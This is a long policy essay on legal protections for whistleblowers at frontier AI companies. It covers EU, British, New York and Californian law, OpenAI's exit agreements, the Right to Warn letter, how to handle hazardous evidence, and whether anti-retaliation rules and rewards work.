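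A whistleblower may report internally or to a public authority, in either order, though governments are supposed to encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the problem and she sees no risk of retaliation. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. Governments must designate authorities to receive external reports. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days, and then has three months to say what they have done or plan to do. An authority may take six months in justified cases. An authority that receives a report meant for another one must pass it on.

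Article 15 protects someone who goes public if any one of these conditions holds:

- she reported to an authority, whether or not she had reported internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", as in an emergency or where there is a risk of irreversible damage;
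- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

The word "may" in the second condition helps the whistleblower, since she doesn't have to show that the danger is imminent. The third condition helps her less when the authority is honest but lacks expertise. It requires that the prospect of effective action be low because of the "particular circumstances of the case", and a company would argue that a general shortage of AI experts is not particular to any case.

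Once she qualifies, the directive gives her strong protection. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. Under SB 53 she would first have to show that her report contributed to the employer's decision. No contract or arbitration agreement can waive her rights under the directive. But the directive doesn't affect national rules on classified information, which could matter to employees who test models for weapons risks with a government's help.

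### Article 87 of the AI Act

The directive's list of fields does not include AI, but Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems and models, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Like much of the Act, Article 87 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted shortly before that date, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's original proposal for the package did not change Article 87, so the protection appears to have started on time. Until the postponed rules apply, however, employees have less to report, because companies cannot yet infringe them.

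Employees of frontier developers lose little by this, because the duties that matter most to them had already started in August 2025. Those duties apply to companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These companies must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duty to mitigate is so broad that an employee who thinks her company is ignoring a serious danger can often describe it as a likely breach, so an illegality test protects nearly as many warnings as a danger test would.

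An employee can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In November 2025 the Office opened an online tool through which insiders can report in any official EU language, attach documents, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report to an EU body in the same way as those who report to a national authority. Until August 2026, however, the tool offered confidentiality, but Article 87 of the AI Act did not yet protect its users against retaliation. An employee whose name came out was protected only if her report also concerned something the directive already covered, such as product safety. Her claim still depends on national law, and a country whose statute lists the covered EU laws one by one may still need to add the AI Act.

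### British law

Britain left the EU before the deadline for implementing the directive. Its own rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, and apply in England, Wales and Scotland.

Section 43B of the 1996 Act lists what a worker may report: a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment in April 2026. The worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show one of these and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Tribunals consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, which of their interests are at stake, how serious it is and who is responsible, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government’s New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026).

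Danger to health or safety is on section 43B's list whether or not anyone has broken a law, so British workers have long had a danger test, with no minimum number of casualties. The danger must have happened, be happening or be likely. In *Kraus v Penspen* (2003), which concerned a breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. Even on that reading, a warning about a 5% chance of disaster might still qualify, because section 43B requires that someone is likely to be endangered, not that anyone is likely to die. A model that can give strangers real help with a pathogen arguably endangers people even if nobody ever uses it for that purpose.

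The sections that follow set the tiers.

| Section | Recipient | What the worker needs beyond section 43B |
|---|---|---|
| 43C | Her employer, or another person responsible for the problem | Nothing |
| 43D | A lawyer, to get legal advice | Nothing |
| 43E | A minister, if she works for certain public bodies | Nothing |
| 43F | A "prescribed person", usually a regulator | A reasonable belief that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
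| 43G | Anyone else, including the press | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, one of three reasons for going further, and reasonable conduct overall |
| 43H | Anyone else, about an exceptionally serious failure | The same as for 43G, but without needing one of the three reasons |

Under section 43G, any of three reasons is enough for a worker to go beyond her employer or a regulator: she has already told one of them substantially the same thing, she reasonably expects her employer to retaliate if she reports to either, or there is no prescribed regulator and she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence. A tribunal then decides whether the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances. It considers whom she told, how serious the problem was and whether it was continuing, whether she broke a confidence that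 her employer owed to someone else, what the employer or regulator had done about any earlier report, and whether she followed the employer's procedure. Doyle Clayton's *Employment Law Guide 2026* says that the law protects some disclosures to the press or on social media only in limited circumstances.

Section 43H lets a worker disclose an exceptionally serious failure outside her employer without having told anyone first. The Act doesn't define "exceptionally serious", and the failure must actually meet that standard, whereas elsewhere the Act usually requires only a reasonable belief. A worker who relies on the section therefore risks a tribunal rating the danger lower than she did. The tribunal must pay particular attention to who received the disclosure, so telling an expert discreetly is safer than going public.

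Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) explains that British workers generally don't have to report internally first. It adds that an employee can claim unfair dismissal from her first day at work, without the usual cap on compensation. But the disclosure must have been the only or principal reason for the dismissal, which is harder to prove than that it was a contributing factor.

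### What the British government is asking

On 12 October 2026 the government opened the consultation in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). It closes on 8 January 2027, and Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) expects the government to respond later that year. The law has not yet changed.

The UK government is consulting on whether the existing list of wrongdoing is wide enough to cover misuse of public funds, abuse of authority, and risks from AI to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). A separate AI category would add little for an employee who fears a biological weapon, because the existing category of danger to health and safety already covers that. It would help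 more with lapses such as poor protection of model weights against foreign spies, which may break no law and endanger nobody directly.

Another argument is clarity. Workers could report sexual harassment before April 2026, but only as something else on the list, such as a danger to health and safety. The UK Government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet* says that naming it separately gives workers and employers clarity and may encourage more people to speak up. An engineer deciding whether to report a model may find it just as hard to tell whether a clause about health and safety covers her.

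The government is also consulting on whether workers should still need to believe that their information is "substantially true" before they tell a regulator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) gives the argument for dropping this test, that workers may avoid internal channels for fear of retaliation and should find it easier to reach a regulator. Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) warns that dropping it could bring more speculative allegations and more work for regulators. The case for dropping the test seems stronger for AI, where one employee may see a worrying result without the rest of the evaluation, and where a regulator can demand documents that she can't get. Disclosures to the public would still have to meet separate, stricter conditions.

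Workers also have to find the right regulator on a list of more than 90. Withers reports that some people want a central Office of the Whistleblower to receive disclosures and pass them on. The government's initial view is that such an office is unnecessary, and it is asking whether an AI-assisted tool that points workers to the right body would be more proportionate. The tool would help little if no regulator on the list is responsible for frontier models.

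Other proposals would bring Britain closer to the EU. Employers with at least 50 employees might have to run a reporting procedure and follow up on disclosures, possibly under rules modelled on Ireland's version of the directive. The government is also considering protection for non-executive directors. Their job is to scrutinise management, but Howard Kennedy points out that they may have no protection if they suffer for it. Protection would matter at an AI company whose board is the last internal check on a release.

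### New York's portal

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report "dangerous" conduct as well as potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her confidential portal gives employees in New York an obvious place to go outside their company, so they don't have to search a list of 90 bodies.

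The attorney general's power to act on a tip is less certain, because a dangerous release may break no law. Mondaq lists laws her office could use, including the state's data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and, once it takes effect, the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to publish their safety measures. In November James created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and to give investigators across her office technical help, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit may make it more likely that a technical complaint reaches someone who understands it.

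The attorney general can promise to keep a whistleblower's name confidential, but the portal doesn't protect anyone from retaliation. That protection comes from section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which normally requires workers to try telling their employer first. A worker who skips that step because the portal looked like an official invitation could lose the protection, unless one of the section's exceptions applies.

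An employee in San Francisco can also use the New York attorney general's portal, but SB 53's protection for reports of danger wouldn't cover her, because that office is not among the recipients the law lists. She would have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation of law. She would be better protected if she sent the same report to California's attorney general.

### Five days before a release

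Suppose an employee discovers, five days before her company plans to release a new model, that it helps testers get past the steps that usually stop an amateur from making a biological weapon. Her managers have read the results but think the model offers little more than a good textbook does.

Suppose an employee tells her managers that a planned model release is too dangerous. If her EU country's law gives no more than the minimum in the EU Whistleblower Directive, that conversation may not count as a protected report, because the directive protects internal reports made through the company's reporting channel. She should file a written report there, and she can also go to the EU's AI Office the same day. The company may not have broken any rule yet, since the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but she can report a breach that is very likely to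 occur. She needs reasonable grounds to think that the release would breach the duty to mitigate systemic risk. She can have those grounds even if her managers disagree, though a court would want to know why the standard argument against her view didn't convince her.

The AI Office can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but nothing obliges it to decide by Saturday. The directive allows seven days just to acknowledge a report, so waiting for the time limit to expire before going public would not help her. She would have to rely on imminent or manifest danger. That argument is strongest if the company is about to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. If people will reach the model only through the company's servers, the company can switch it off later, and a court might decide that she should have given the AI Office longer. The company would also argue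 that only the release was imminent, because making a weapon takes months. Her best reply is that the directive expressly mentions irreversible damage, and that nobody can take back instructions the model has already given out.

If she goes public, the directive protects her only for disclosing what she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. She can say that the model failed a weapons test and that the company is releasing it anyway. She doesn't need to publish the model's answers, which could help someone make the weapon. Even if she is careful, she may lose her job within days, and the presumption of retaliation helps her only if a court decides, perhaps a year or more later, that she met the conditions of Article 15.

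In London, danger to health or safety would be enough, even without a likely breach of law. Her conversation with her managers already counts as a disclosure to her employer, since section 43C requires no special channel. Finding a regulator is harder. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, would probably understand the result best, but it is not a regulator and was not among the prescribed persons in 2025. The nearest fit is probably the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with risks to the public from work activities. It regulates laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but not language models. She could also tell a member of parliament, because MPs are prescribed for any matter that falls to another prescribed body.

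If she emails the Institute anyway, she can use section 43G, because she has already told her managers the same thing. She must reasonably believe that both the test result and her claim about what it means are substantially true, and her managers dispute the second. But a confidential email to government experts, five days before a release that could contribute to mass deaths, is about as reasonable as a disclosure outside the prescribed list can be. A post on social media that evening, before the Institute could reply, would be much harder to defend. Section 43H matters more to a colleague who first sees the result late on Friday and has told nobody.

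If the company dismisses her, she has seven days to ask an employment tribunal for interim relief, which would usually keep her salary coming until the full hearing. The government is considering extending the deadline to 14 days. To get interim relief, she must show that she is likely to win at the full hearing, including on the reason for her dismissal. That would be much harder if the company said it dismissed her for copying test files and not for sending the email.

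## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and hazardous information

A company that fires a researcher for copying test files will usually rely on an agreement she signed on her first day. People call almost any such agreement an NDA, but American companies can restrict what their staff say in three different ways.

| Restraint | What it forbids | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Revealing non-public information that the agreement covers | Dismissal, damages, an injunction |
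| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticising the company, even truthfully and from public facts | Damages, repayment of severance, sometimes equity |
| Trade secret law | Taking, using or revealing a valuable secret without the owner's consent | Damages, an injunction, occasionally prison |

An NDA may cover nearly everything an employee learns at work, including meetings and memos that would be useless to a competitor. A company that sues over a breach has to show what it lost, which is often difficult, but few engineers can comfortably afford to defend the case.

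Trade secret law can apply even to someone who signed nothing, provided she had a duty to keep the secret. The information's value must come from being unknown to people who could profit from it. A method for training a model plainly qualifies. The fact that executives overruled the safety team usually doesn't qualify, because a competitor couldn't build anything with it. Evaluation results are harder to classify, since a competitor might learn from them which safeguards work. The company can recover its losses and, if the breach was wilful and malicious, up to twice that amount in addition. The federal trade secret crimes require, roughly, that the person meant to benefit a foreign government or to give someone other than the owner an economic advantage, so they fit an engineer who takes code to a competitor much better than one who warns a newspaper.

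### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo signed an NDA when he joined OpenAI, and it still applied when he left in April 2024. He refused to sign the non-disparagement clause in the company's exit papers because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, even though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox the following month. Willison (2024) quotes her report that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

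In an article that Hasnain quotes, Vox reported that a letter that came with the papers gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* cites Vox's reporting that some had only seven days, and that people who wanted to consult a lawyer first were pressured.

It isn't clear that the promises were enforceable. A new promise in a contract normally needs a new benefit in return, such as severance pay, and OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. The company could have replied that employees had never owned their equity outright, because its corporate documents gave it wide powers to cancel that equity. An employee with a week to decide and most of her savings at stake could not easily risk losing that argument.

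Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, though he should have. Vox then published corporate documents from April 2023 with his signature that contained the powers to cancel equity, though the signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. The declaration supported a brief by 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

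On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of former staff. Outsiders couldn't easily find out who was still bound, because anyone under the original terms would break them by saying so. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the company had not said whether it might bar its critics from ever selling their equity, which would leave that equity worth little.

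The reversal also left the NDAs in place. In June 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged, among other things, that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for tips. In a follow-up letter of 1 July, they asked the SEC to enforce its rules against such agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A month later Senator Grassley wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). The SEC had replied to the complaint by mid-July,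 but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and Saunders were among the 13 people behind the open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

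- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
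- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Saunders explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that these demands cover progressively more sensitive information. The first covers opinions and public facts. The third adds confidential information, such as internal discussions, but excludes anything that would help another company copy the technology. The fourth covers all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets if necessary.

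The fourth demand is the most controversial because it would let an employee decide that the company's process had failed. The signatories limited it by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first and reveal no more than they need to. In Saunders' example, an employee reports a concern and speaks to a reporter after the company misses its own 30-day deadline for replying, so a company could keep its staff from going to reporters by answering them on time.

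The signatories gave few details of actual dangers. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the signatories' agreements may explain why the charges seemed thin. That is plausible, but a reader can't tell whether an employee is withholding a serious secret or has none.

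### What the companies have changed

OpenAI made its whistleblowing policy for staff public in October 2024, before any other frontier developer had done so. That version described AI safety concerns as violations of law, regulation or company policy. Its replacement, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff may report to an outside authority without telling the company. But the policy classes leaks to the media as misconduct, and lists taking documents out of the company's systems as theft unless the law protects it. Only an appendix for EU staff mentions that the law may sometimes protect them if they go public.

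AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier company has published. But it says employees probably could not enforce the policy's promises beyond what statutes already guarantee, because American technology companies usually employ people at will. By January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable.

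Some whistleblowing policies may be better than companies' failure to publish them suggests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9 overall, slightly ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, despite giving it only 2 for making its policy accessible. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0.

Companies can also weaken policies that no law requires. The largest AI developers had weakened important safety commitments by July 2026, according to a Future of Life Institute report described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter, credited the company for dropping its non-disparagement clauses but said staff might still fear dismissal and lawsuits, as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks'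 of AI* reported. Whether those fears are justified depends more on secrecy law than on company policy.

### Legal limits on secrecy

SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose breaks the rule, and the wording of an agreement alone may be enough to break it. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although the SEC knew of no employee who had been silenced by it. Whistleblower Network News noted in its report on the OpenAI complaint that the rules apply to privately held companies as well as listed ones.

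An engineer can use the rule if she suspects, for example, that her company told investors it had completed safety tests that it had skipped. She need not allege a crime, because many securities violations are only civil. But a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation, so the rule does not cover a warning about a danger that the company has described honestly. It also does not cover any disclosure to the press.

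The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 contains a more useful protection (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). It gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in documents that they file in court under seal. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) argues that this rarely noticed immunity could help expose discrimination by algorithms that companies keep secret.

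The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press or reports of a danger that breaks no law. But it does cover suspected violations that aren't crimes, so SB 53 made it more valuable to AI workers. A researcher who suspects that her company is ignoring its published safety framework can now show California's attorney general the trade secrets that prove it. The immunity doesn't appear to cover disclosures to foreign officials, so if an OpenAI engineer had reported the Medicare breach to Services Australia in August 2026, she would have been wise to leave out any trade secrets.

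Section 1833(b) deals with liability under trade secret law, so a company might still sue an employee for breach of an NDA. The employee could then rely on the public-policy exception, under which a court may refuse to enforce a contract if the public interest against enforcement clearly outweighs the reasons for it. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), for instance, a federal appeals court would not let a drug company use settlement agreements to stop employees from talking to the agency investigating it for sexual harassment.

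This exception could cover a safety warning that alleges no crime, and even a disclosure to the press, because a judge can consider public safety directly, but nobody could safely rely on it for either. Judges look for public policy mainly in statutes, and few statutes yet deal with dangerous models. They are also likely to ask why the employee couldn't have gone to an official instead of a reporter. How much she takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of company data. A federal appeals court held that the exception, if it existed, would not excuse copying on that scale.

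California's SB 53 goes further for the employees it covers. It prohibits contracts that would prevent them from making the reports it protects, including reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law. Reports to the press are not protected. Other employees, such as product engineers, depend on Section 1102.5, which still allows companies to act against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. They are therefore safer if they leave trade secrets out of their reports. S. 1792 would stop contracts from waiving its protections nationwide, but it is not law.

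European law gives whistleblowers more protection. British law voids an agreement to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The EU directive allows a whistleblower to lawfully reveal a trade secret if she meets its conditions, including those for going public.

### Evidence of danger and dangerous content

American secrecy law is mostly based on who owns information and who receives it, and seldom on whether the information would help someone commit mass murder. For AI disclosures, that last factor is at least as important. The law would be better if it distinguished evidence of danger, which helps people judge whether a danger exists, from dangerous content, which helps people cause the harm.

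Suppose a researcher has an internal memo saying that a model helped untrained testers through most of the steps for growing a dangerous virus, and that managers approved its release anyway. The memo is almost entirely evidence rather than hazardous information. A terrorist who read it would not learn how to grow the virus, but he would learn which model to try. If people can already use the model, that risk might justify giving the company a few days to add safeguards.

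The transcript of the evaluation is better evidence, because a biologist can check whether the model's answers were correct and whether the testers exaggerated. But some of those answers may be usable instructions. An edited version could keep the questions, the scores and the biologists' comments and leave out the technical steps. The researcher might not recognise every dangerous detail, so she would need an expert to check even that version before she gave it to a newspaper.

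A complete working protocol for the virus proves the danger only to the few people qualified to see that it would work, and it is hazardous in the hands of almost anyone else. Newspaper readers would learn no more from reading the steps than from a specialist's statement that the model had supplied them.

The weights are the most dangerous of the four. Someone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, train away its safeguards and ask it for many things besides viruses. An investigator who needs to repeat the test can do so on the company's own systems. If the researcher fears the company will substitute a safer model before he arrives, she can give him a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that would no longer match if anyone altered them. He could not use the hash to reconstruct the model.

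The law should protect an employee who discloses the memo to anyone the usual conditions allow, including reporters. It should protect disclosure of the full transcript, and of as much of a protocol as investigators need, only to an authority that can store them safely. It should not protect anyone who publishes the protocol or takes the weights, however sincere her reasons. Unlike other whistleblowers, someone who publishes a protocol makes the decision about the danger for everyone, because nobody can then stop people from getting the protocol.

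Some disclosures will be hard to classify. An explanation of exactly how testers got round a safeguard is strong evidence that the safeguard is weak, but it also shows readers how to get round it. An employee who reasonably believed she had removed the dangerous parts should keep her protection if she missed one. If she wrongly attached the protocol to the memo, she should still be protected for disclosing the memo, although the company could hold her responsible for the attachment.

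### Who decides what is hazardous

If the law withdraws protection from people who disclose hazardous information, companies could abuse the rule by labelling anything embarrassing "hazardous", and an employee without training in biology may not dare to disagree. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have already lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Governments have overused secrecy too. In 1971 Solicitor General Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication.

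One answer is to give the company's label no legal effect. The company would have to prove in court that the particular passage would have given real help to someone trying to cause mass harm, and that the employee should have realised this. The law could also list the kinds of content that count as hazardous, such as synthesis instructions, working attack code and weights. Test scores, staff warnings and decisions to release a model would never count, however badly they reflected on the company. But rules about proof would give the employee only limited help, because a court would apply them long after she had to decide whether to disclose.

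An employee would be better off if she could send the whole file, without having to classify it, to a cleared recipient, meaning a person or body that the government has vetted and equipped to receive dangerous information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes suitable precautions for outsiders who check whether a company is following its safety framework, including background checks, supervised reading rooms and logs of every file a reviewer opens. It also cites a study that counted 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties. A cleared body should therefore be small, and an employee should normally tell it where the dangerous files are instead of carrying them out herself.

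The recipient also needs to be independent of both the company and any official who wants the model released. Saunders suggests an outside body that protects the details but can say publicly that it has received several concerns and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly. American law would have to change to allow disclosures to such a body, because section 1833(b) covers disclosures to officials and lawyers, not to independent laboratories. The three outside researchers with whom Leopold Aschenbrenner shared information would not have qualified, even if they had kept it secret.

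A cleared recipient may still act slowly or side with the company. The law could set it a deadline, shorter when a release is imminent, and let the employee publish the evidence without the dangerous content once the deadline passes. In the virus case, she could then give a reporter the memo but not the protocol, even if the cleared body had done nothing, so the public might have to decide whether to believe her without seeing the best proof.

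## Whether anti-retaliation rules and rewards work

An employee who can legally hand over a memo still has to decide whether to do it. Legislators can influence her decision by giving her a remedy if her employer retaliates, letting her report anonymously so that her employer doesn't know whom to blame, or paying her if her report proves useful.

### What one report might cost

Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and will receive $1.2 million of equity over the next three years if she stays. She wants to report a danger under her own name and thinks there is a 25% chance that the company will dismiss her for it. Dismissal would cost her the equity and, if she needed 18 months to find similar work, $450,000 in salary. Her total loss would be $1.65 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $412,500.

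A remedy reduces this cost only if she wins. Suppose she has a 30% chance of winning $450,000 in back pay after three years. That chance is worth $135,000 on average, about 8% of what she lost. S. 1792 would double back pay, which would raise the figure to 16%. Interest may compensate her for the wait, but she would still have to cover her rent in the meantime. She would do much better if the court counted the lost equity as pay or gave her back her job, but she can't rely on either.

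Now suppose she could report anonymously, and that this cut her chance of dismissal to 5%. Anonymity could make a later lawsuit harder to win, because she would have to prove that the company knew she had made the report. In the table, her assumed chance of winning after an anonymous report is zero.

| Her position | Chance of dismissal | Average loss if dismissed | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
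| Named, no remedy | 25% | $1,650,000 | $412,500 |
| Named, back pay | 25% | $1,515,000 | $378,750 |
| Named, double back pay | 25% | $1,380,000 | $345,000 |
| Anonymous, no remedy | 5% | $1,650,000 | $82,500 |

A whistleblower can collect a reward without having suffered retaliation, but only if her report leads to a fine. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance of that, she would need a reward of $3.45 million to cover an expected cost of $345,000. If the reward is 30% of the fine, the company would have to pay $11.5 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

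The probabilities are invented, and an engineer with several job offers would lose much less. The table also leaves out SB 53's temporary court orders and the possibility that a company that expects to pay might not dismiss her. But an average payout of $270,000 is a weak deterrent when a company has a major product launch at stake.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides evidence on how people decide to blow the whistle. It uses a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on a case, using mostly interviews and articles from major newspapers, and filled in 58 fields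 on the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the person's apparent motives. Where the sources were unclear, the study gives a range.

At least 27 of the 30 were insiders. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation and half outside it, but at least 25 eventually reported it outside. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, including six to nine whose employers unjustly dismissed them, so the 25% in the engineer's example is within the study's range. At least four received death threats, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 13 to 17.

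Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in 26 cases, a grudge in at least ten and a financial motive in eight. Among the things that might have discouraged people from reporting, social pressure appeared in at least 14 cases, fear of retaliation in 13 and doubt that anyone would act on the report in 12. Laws against retaliation don't address that doubt, because an engineer who is confident of keeping her job may still see no point in writing to an office that has never tested a language model.

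Only four people are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. Winner sent a classified report to a news site, and the FBI traced her partly because only six people had printed it. AI companies can keep similar records of who opens an evaluation file, so an employee who leaves her name off a report to an anonymous portal may still be identified.

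The study's recommendations go well beyond an anonymous portal. Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to:

- pay a large share of any sanction, perhaps more than the 10–30% usual in American finance, with sanctions high enough to make breaking the law unprofitable;
- enforce a ban on retaliation, if possible without waiting for complaints, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence;
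- accept anonymous tips through lawyers or an online platform, and secure its own computers;
- employ enough staff to investigate tips, and make itself known and trusted in the industry;
- advise employees who aren't sure whether they have reasonable cause to report.

Judging from the interviews and press reports, the case for the last two seems strongest, because many of the 30 were under great stress and doubted that anyone would act. The sample contains much less evidence about money. Beri and Baker count only four people who used a legal process that could have paid them, and one of them filed a retaliation complaint, which compensates for a loss but doesn't award a share of a fine. Their argument for rewards rests mainly on economic theory and experiments by other researchers.

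A sample of known whistleblowers can't show why other people stayed silent. If 87% of whistleblowers had moral motives, 87% of their silent colleagues may have had the same qualms, and conscience would then not explain who spoke. Nor can the study show how many people were silenced by fear, since everyone in it spoke despite any fear they had. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and tried to collect information on colleagues who kept quiet, but they found too little to publish. The sample also favours famous cases, which probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers were anonymous. This may exaggerate retaliation too, since a reporter is more likely to write about an engineer who lost her job than about one whose manager thanked her.

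### How often retaliation complaints succeed

S. 1792 would send retaliation complaints first to the US Labor Department, which has a discouraging record on an earlier law. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage, when officials investigate, and 6.5% of appeals, so the engineer's 30% may be optimistic.

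These figures are old, and many of the complaints may have been weak. They also count only decisions in the employee's favour as wins, so judging the whole system would require counting settlements separately. But Moberly put much of the blame on officials who read the statute's boundaries too narrowly, and SB 53's definition of a covered employee is also open to a narrow reading.

### Evidence on rewards

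The best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities.

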